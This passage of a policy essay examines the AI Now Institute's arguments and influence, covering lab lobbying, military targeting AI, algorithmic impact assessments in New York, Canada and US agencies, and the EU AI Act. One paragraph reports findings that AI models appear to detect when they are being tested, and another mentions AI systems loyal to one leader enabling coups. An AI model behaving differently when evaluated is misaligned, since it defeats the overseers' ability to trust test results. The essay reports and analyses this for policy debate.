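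But other tech leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Their objection is odd if the warnings are simply good advertising. The concern is also much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about keeping ultraintelligent machines under control in 1965. More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), even though many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

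Companies' actions on legislation are a better test than their statements. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accused tech companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Bores after he sponsored an AI safety bill.

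On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

A cynical company might make that proposal because a voluntary agreement could delay binding law, while a worried one might make it because slowing down alone would only give a competitor the lead. It would be easier to tell the two apart if OpenAI backed a law to enforce the limits and stopped fighting audits.

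Some people who take the danger seriously have made a related criticism of Amodei. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California passed a fairly light transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT came out, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. On that timetable, starting with transparency leaves very little time to add stricter rules later.

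Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an "apparent conflict" between people concerned with AI's immediate harms and people concerned with its future risks. The two groups' concerns about concentrated power overlap a good deal. A safety group's plan for slowing the race to superintelligence, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), lists concentrated power in countries and companies as a danger alongside loss of control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains one way power could become concentrated. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that need.

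The two groups disagree about remedies. The slowdown plan calls for an international deal under which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely. AI Now would worry, with some reason, that such a deal could protect the companies already in it. But breaking up those companies might create more competing labs, which would be harder to slow down.

### What safety meant before AI

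Khlaaf worked on safety in nuclear power, defence and aviation before she helped OpenAI with its early safety frameworks. She told Democracy Now! that AI companies are "reinventing safety". A traditional safety engineer asks what a system is for, how it could fail, who would get hurt, and how often society will tolerate that. The engineer must then show that the design stays within that limit. In Khlaaf's view, AI companies ask instead whether a model is autonomous or has intentions, which makes the model seem responsible for decisions that the company made.

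Khlaaf and Myers West developed the argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). During the Cold War, early risk analyses of nuclear systems helped establish how much danger society would accept from critical technology. No comparable public decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that labs and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with looser standards, justifying them by pointing to an arms race and existential risk. If a rival's AI might threaten a country's survival, deploying an unreliable system in response can start to seem acceptable, and this fear of disaster makes one more likely.

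Safety researchers have a good answer to part of this critique. A valve behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching, but AI models appear to detect when they are being tested, according to UK AI Security Institute findings reported by Notebookcheck. If a model can detect a test, its score may not predict how it behaves afterwards. Checking whether a model is reliable therefore includes asking whether it deceives people.

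*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, adapts for AI a method used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where developers make a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An AI developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop it. But someone still has to decide what "safe enough" means, and Khlaaf is right that the companies have mostly decided this for themselves.

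AI Now's own model is drug regulation. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is both safe and effective. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, examines which parts of this approach could apply to AI. Much of the agency's power comes from its control of the market, because a company that cannot sell a drug without approval has a strong incentive to produce evidence about it. An equivalent rule for AI would require the seller of a diagnostic chatbot to show that it improves diagnosis, not only that it is harmless.

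AI products, however, are harder to define than drugs. A hospital's chatbot may combine one company's model with another's software, and either company can change its part after approval. A single agency modeled on the FDA would also depart from the 2018 report's preference for regulators in each sector. But many people who fear extinction also want testing before release. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models.

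### Language models in the kill chain

AI Now's military work applies this idea of safety to systems that help choose whom to kill. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker objected that policy on dangerous AI had concentrated on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, when armies were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. A rule that applies only to models trained with very large amounts of compute would miss many of those uses, because smaller models can also add names to target lists.

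Khlaaf and her co-authors were particularly worried about commercial models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including personal information that could help an army or its enemy identify and track people. Attackers can also plant misleading material where developers are likely to collect it. The authors concluded that governments may have to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial models altogether.

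That would be expensive if the commercial models are the best ones available. There is also a reason to emphasize biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system. But that higher potential death toll does not justify neglecting the systems already in use.

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, released *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project about AI's role in war. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that militaries now link several AI systems along this chain, and that errors in one carry over to the next. As a hypothetical example, if four steps were each 90 percent accurate and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66 percent of the time.

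One of Khlaaf's real examples comes from Gaza, where a language model used by the Israeli military confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Somebody caught that mistake, but Khlaaf worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which is likely to get worse when people are in a hurry.

She also put the systems' baseline accuracy at 30 to 60 percent, without specifying the task. The range resembles figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 for Maven, the American military's targeting system. Maven recognised tanks about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. These image-recognition results are a weak guide to how well a 2026 language model translates or summarises intelligence.

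### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab at least twice. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* puts the dead at between 175 and 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Khlaaf put the figure at 160, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that about 120 children were killed. Within days the press and Congress were asking whether Claude, Anthropic's model, had picked the school as a target. Maven, which Palantir supplies, reportedly ran Claude at the time.

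Khlaaf said it was still unclear whether AI was the cause, and that militaries often use AI "to launder accountability". Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

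If the intelligence was out of date, a more accurate model might not have helped, since it could have processed the old record perfectly and still recommended the school. Armies made this kind of mistake before they had language models. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed a faulty method of locating the target and databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

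AI could still have mattered by speeding up targeting. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to approve a recommendation, but very little to find out whether a building has become a school. Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

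AI Now's strongest argument concerns the lack of records. After an American airstrike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024, a senior official said the strikes had used AI targeting. According to Newcastle University (2026), the military has since said that it cannot tell which individual strikes involved AI. Without a log of what the software recommended and what the officers checked, neither Palantir nor Khlaaf can show whether Palantir's system was at fault. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades so that investigators can work out what caused a crash.

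## What governments took up

People mean three things when they say AI Now has influenced governments. The first is adoption, where a government takes up an AI Now proposal and credits the institute. The second is agreement, where a law matches something AI Now and many other groups had asked for. The third is appointment, where people from AI Now take public posts. Adoption would be the best evidence that the reports changed policy, but none of the cases below clearly qualifies. Most are agreement, though Canada's comes close to adoption. Appointments are easy to document but show only that someone had a chance to influence policy.

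### Assessing a system before buying it

AI Now's most detailed proposal for governments was the algorithmic impact assessment, a public review of an automated decision system modelled on environmental impact assessment. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, set out the steps:

1. The agency publishes its own definition of an automated decision system.
2. It discloses each system it uses or plans to use, with its purpose, reach and timetable.
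3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and explains how it will deal with them.
4. It proposes a plan for giving outside researchers access soon after launch, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this.
6. People who think the assessment was inadequate can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
7. The agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

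The agency discloses all this before it commits to the system, because that is when it has the most bargaining power and can still refuse to sign unless the vendor waives trade secrecy over test results. The process also covers systems that agencies get without buying them. Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

Outside access matters because some harms only show up in aggregate. Reisman and colleagues cite New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which more than 80 percent of the people stopped were Black or Latino. An explanation of one stop would not have revealed that pattern. They also admit that unpaid auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers, and suggest that governments fund an oversight body or pay the auditors.

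### New York City's task force

New York City passed its own law before the framework came out, so the city can't have copied the framework. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated systems and let the public test them. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a later draft replaced these requirements with a public list of systems and a task force to study them. The council passed the final version, which dropped the list as well, by 47 votes to 0.

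Whittaker was appointed to the task force, but the position gave her little power. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced the members, the chairs admitted that they had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not reviewed any that the city used. The city did not plan to give them a list. AI Now then published its own chart of known systems, compiled from news reports and public documents.

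AI Now and other advocacy groups criticized the task force in a "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*. It is a partisan account by people who had campaigned for disclosure, but its main facts come from public hearings. The official report appeared in November 2019 and described its recommendations as advisory (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The mayor also created an algorithms officer post. According to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), City Hall said the officer would continue the work, while Richardson thought the city wanted to "seem like they did something".

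The council later restored part of what it had dropped. A week after the task force reported, another council member introduced a bill to require annual reporting, and since 2022 a local law has required city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. Agencies disclose this information after the fact, and the law does not provide the outside access or the right to sue that AI Now wanted.

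### Canada's questionnaire

Canada went further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system. Systems already in use had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of how to apply an American risk framework in Canada.

The evidence that AI Now influenced Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the shared name and similar wording. Corriveau described the plan in *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* while advising the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. Its goals include increasing the capacity to evaluate automated decision systems and opening them to public consultation and external review, and Reisman and colleagues had already listed very similar goals. The government probably borrowed from AI Now,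 but neither Corriveau nor the official description of the tool mentions the institute, and other people were working on impact assessments at the time.

The Canadian version works quite differently from AI Now's. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that gets at least 80 percent of the safeguard points can take 15 percent off its risk score. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, with stricter rules at higher levels.

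A system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53 percent of the maximum, falls in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also scores 60 points for safeguards, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45 percent. That moves the system to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so an unknown answer to a risk question is scored as the lowest risk.

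Canada kept a good deal of public disclosure. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Immigration lawyer William Tao learned from documents published with one of them that an applicant's travel history and country of origin affected how software sorted applications, which is useful information for lawyers whose clients have been refused permits.

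Outside access is much weaker. An expert from a university or another organisation may review the system, but the department commissions the review. Enforcement also looked weak in the early years. In the official *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found only five published assessments and no disciplinary action. They suggested that the pandemic had diverted staff and that some departments might not have known about the rules.

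### American federal agencies

According to the AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief Archives*, the institute sent comments on federal AI guidelines in December 2023 to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the management of federal agencies. The office issued its rules the following March, requiring impact assessments for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and consultation with affected communities. Many groups had asked for such rules, so they show only that the office and AI Now agreed.

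The Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept the assessments. Under memorandum M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. The new memorandum dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies still publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but they don't have to publish the assessments, and the independent reviewer can work for the same agency.

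| Scheme | Public disclosure | Outside access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Now's framework (2018) | Systems and assessments, before the agency commits | Researchers after launch, and a right to sue |
| New York City's task force law (2018) | None required | None required |
| Canada's directive | Assessments and peer review findings, before launch | Reviewers whom the department chooses |
| American federal rules (2025) | A yearly inventory of uses | None required |

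Governments were willing to assess themselves, and some to publish the results, but none of these three gave outside researchers a right to examine the system. That right was the part of AI Now's framework that could have exposed a dishonest or careless assessment.

### Biometrics and the European ban

*Regulating Biometrics* (2020), a collection of case studies that Kak edited for AI Now, examined laws on technologies such as facial recognition and fingerprinting. One lesson was that enforcement works better when ordinary people can sue. Under a 2008 Illinois law, a person can claim $1,000 or more from a company that collects face or fingerprint data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the law.

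The collection also warned against making accuracy the main test, since a more accurate system can make surveillance more effective. Data protection rules often control how an organisation handles biometric data without settling whether it should use the technology at all. Many laws defined biometric data as data that can identify somebody, which could exclude software that guesses an unknown person's mood.

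The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoided that last problem by defining biometric data without requiring that it identify a person. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not count pain or fatigue as emotions. The ban also does not cover software that judges mood from written text alone, because text is not biometric data.

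The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only part of what AI Now asked for in 2019. It applies in schools and workplaces, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants, but it leaves out insurance pricing and pain assessment. Police and border guards can also use emotion recognition, although the Act treats this as high-risk and imposes extra duties. The European Parliament had voted to ban police and border use too, but it dropped this demand in negotiations.

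The EU and AI Now clearly agreed about emotion recognition. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, classed police and border uses as high-risk and generally required organisations to tell people when they were using the technology, but did not ban it. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a much wider ban, and European civil liberties groups also campaigned for one. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology. AI Now had made that argument, but so had the psychologists it relied on.

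### General-purpose AI in Europe

The Commission's first draft largely exempted the developers of general-purpose AI models because it regulated AI by its use, and these models had no particular use. Member states then proposed some duties for these developers, with an exemption for any developer that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions.

In April 2023 AI Now helped lead a group of experts who objected to this. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, argued that:

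- The law should define general-purpose AI broadly, and not only as chatbots and image generators.
- These models carry risks of their own, such as reproducing private information, which a company that builds on them cannot fix.
- Regulation should therefore begin with the original developer's choice of data and design.
- A legal disclaimer should not let the developer pass all responsibility to its customers.
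- Lawmakers should not rely on narrow tests that turn into a box-ticking exercise.

The central argument is that a law regulating only the final product can place duties on a company that can't carry them out. For example, a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually can't inspect the training data.

The final Act accepted most of this. Developers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act dropped the general escape by disclaimer but kept a smaller one for finished AI systems. A supplier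 that clearly rules out high-risk uses need not hand over documentation if a customer uses the product for one anyway.

AI Now's group did not get the definition it wanted, which would have included, for instance, statistical models that a government could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are instead that a model took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate language, images or video. This is close to the narrow focus on generative AI that Gebru and colleagues had warned against.

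These duties, which cover the model behind ChatGPT, have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, contain the main protections for somebody in Tammy Dobbs's position. They were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

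The brief had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Other groups were making similar arguments. Muller (2023) had addressed the same question two weeks earlier in *General Purpose AI*. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which is best known for warning about existential risk, also asked for a broad definition. AI Now may have helped persuade lawmakers, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have made the original exemption hard to defend anyway.

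### The Federal Trade Commission

The most important appointments of people from AI Now were at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. Lina Khan, its chair under President Biden, hired Whittaker, Kak and Myers West as AI advisers in 2021, and they served until 2022.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of their partners' revenue or profits, and in some cases a degree of control. The AI developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The findings support AI Now's account of how the deals work, and draw on contracts the institute could not see. The staff did not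 find that anyone had broken the law.

A link between the appointments and the study is plausible but unproven. The advisers had left well before the study began, and regulators in Britain and the EU were looking into the same partnerships.

The study remained on record after the change of administration, but the FTC did not continue the work. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair days after its release, had objected to the part that discussed possible harm to competition. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review investigations from the Biden years for excessive burdens on AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The FTC kept its power to demand information from companies, and under Ferguson it used that power in 2025 to study the effects of companion chatbots on children.

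### Data centres and city politics

AI Now has recently focused more on states and cities. In April 2026 it released a toolkit of policies to "stop rampant AI data center expansion", listed in the AI Now Institute's *Research Archives*. Its closest ties are to New York City, where Kak served on Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team, which Khan helped lead.

On October 19, 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York City, where Mayor Mamdani told the audience that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable. Gizmodo reported that he was backing a major expansion of New York's data-centre moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

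Kak's appointment and Mamdani's support for the moratorium are good evidence that AI Now has a powerful ally, but weaker evidence that the institute changed the mayor's mind. Data centres had become unpopular with many voters because of power bills, noise and water use, and a politician could have noticed this without AI Now's toolkit. The mayor's support also does not itself change the law.

A moratorium on new data centres conflicts somewhat with AI Now's argument about concentrated power, because companies that already own data centres could charge more. Developers can also move to another state. AI Now could reply that residents should not have to pay for competition between cloud companies through higher electricity bills.

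### Three bills in Congress

In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None of them is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which matters to AI Now because it now campaigns locally.

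| Proposal | Main feature | Closest AI Now idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Companies must prove safety first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Outside access, and no escape by disclaimer |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Public scrutiny |

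Schiff's bill is closest to the Zero Trust framework and to AI Now's interest in drug regulation. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The bills only partly resemble AI Now's proposals. In 2018 AI Now preferred to strengthen the agencies that already oversee each sector, whereas the Commerce Department's traditional job is to promote American business. The bills also cover only the most powerful models, so they would not apply to an Idaho benefits formula. Approving models one at a time would not break up the companies that make them. Fear of catastrophic AI, which AI Now thinks is exaggerated, influenced the bills at least as much as the institute's own arguments did.

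### Who bears the cost

Companies and officials have objected to such rules from the beginning. At the 2017 hearing in New York, city officials worried that people could "game" public services once they understood the software. InfoQ (2018) reported that technology companies argued they might have to reveal proprietary information. The AI Now Institute (2019) replied that there was often no evidence that legitimate inspection posed any competitive risk. Reisman and colleagues added that many reviews need only a system's inputs, outputs and basic design, not its source code. That answers most of the trade-secret objection. The worry about gaming is stronger for fraud detection, where publishing the exact warning signs would help people avoid them.

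Another objection is that small firms cannot afford the paperwork. Reisman and colleagues thought that vendors prepared for scrutiny would gain an advantage, but large vendors can usually prepare more easily. Gebru and colleagues argue more convincingly that duties on the original developer relieve the smaller companies that build on its model. That relief does not extend to a start-up that trains its own model, although few start-ups would reach Europe's threshold for the heaviest duties.

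Delay is the most serious drawback, and AI Now said little about it. The environmental reviews on which it modelled its framework took American agencies an average of four and a half years in the 2010s, partly because opponents could sue. A similar wait for software that pays unemployment benefits faster would hurt the people AI Now wants to protect. To limit the burden, Reisman and colleagues would exempt trivial tools such as spell-checkers and let agencies renew an assessment with minimal changes if the system had changed little. Canada's approach of matching the requirements to the stakes is probably better, provided that somebody outside the department checks the score.
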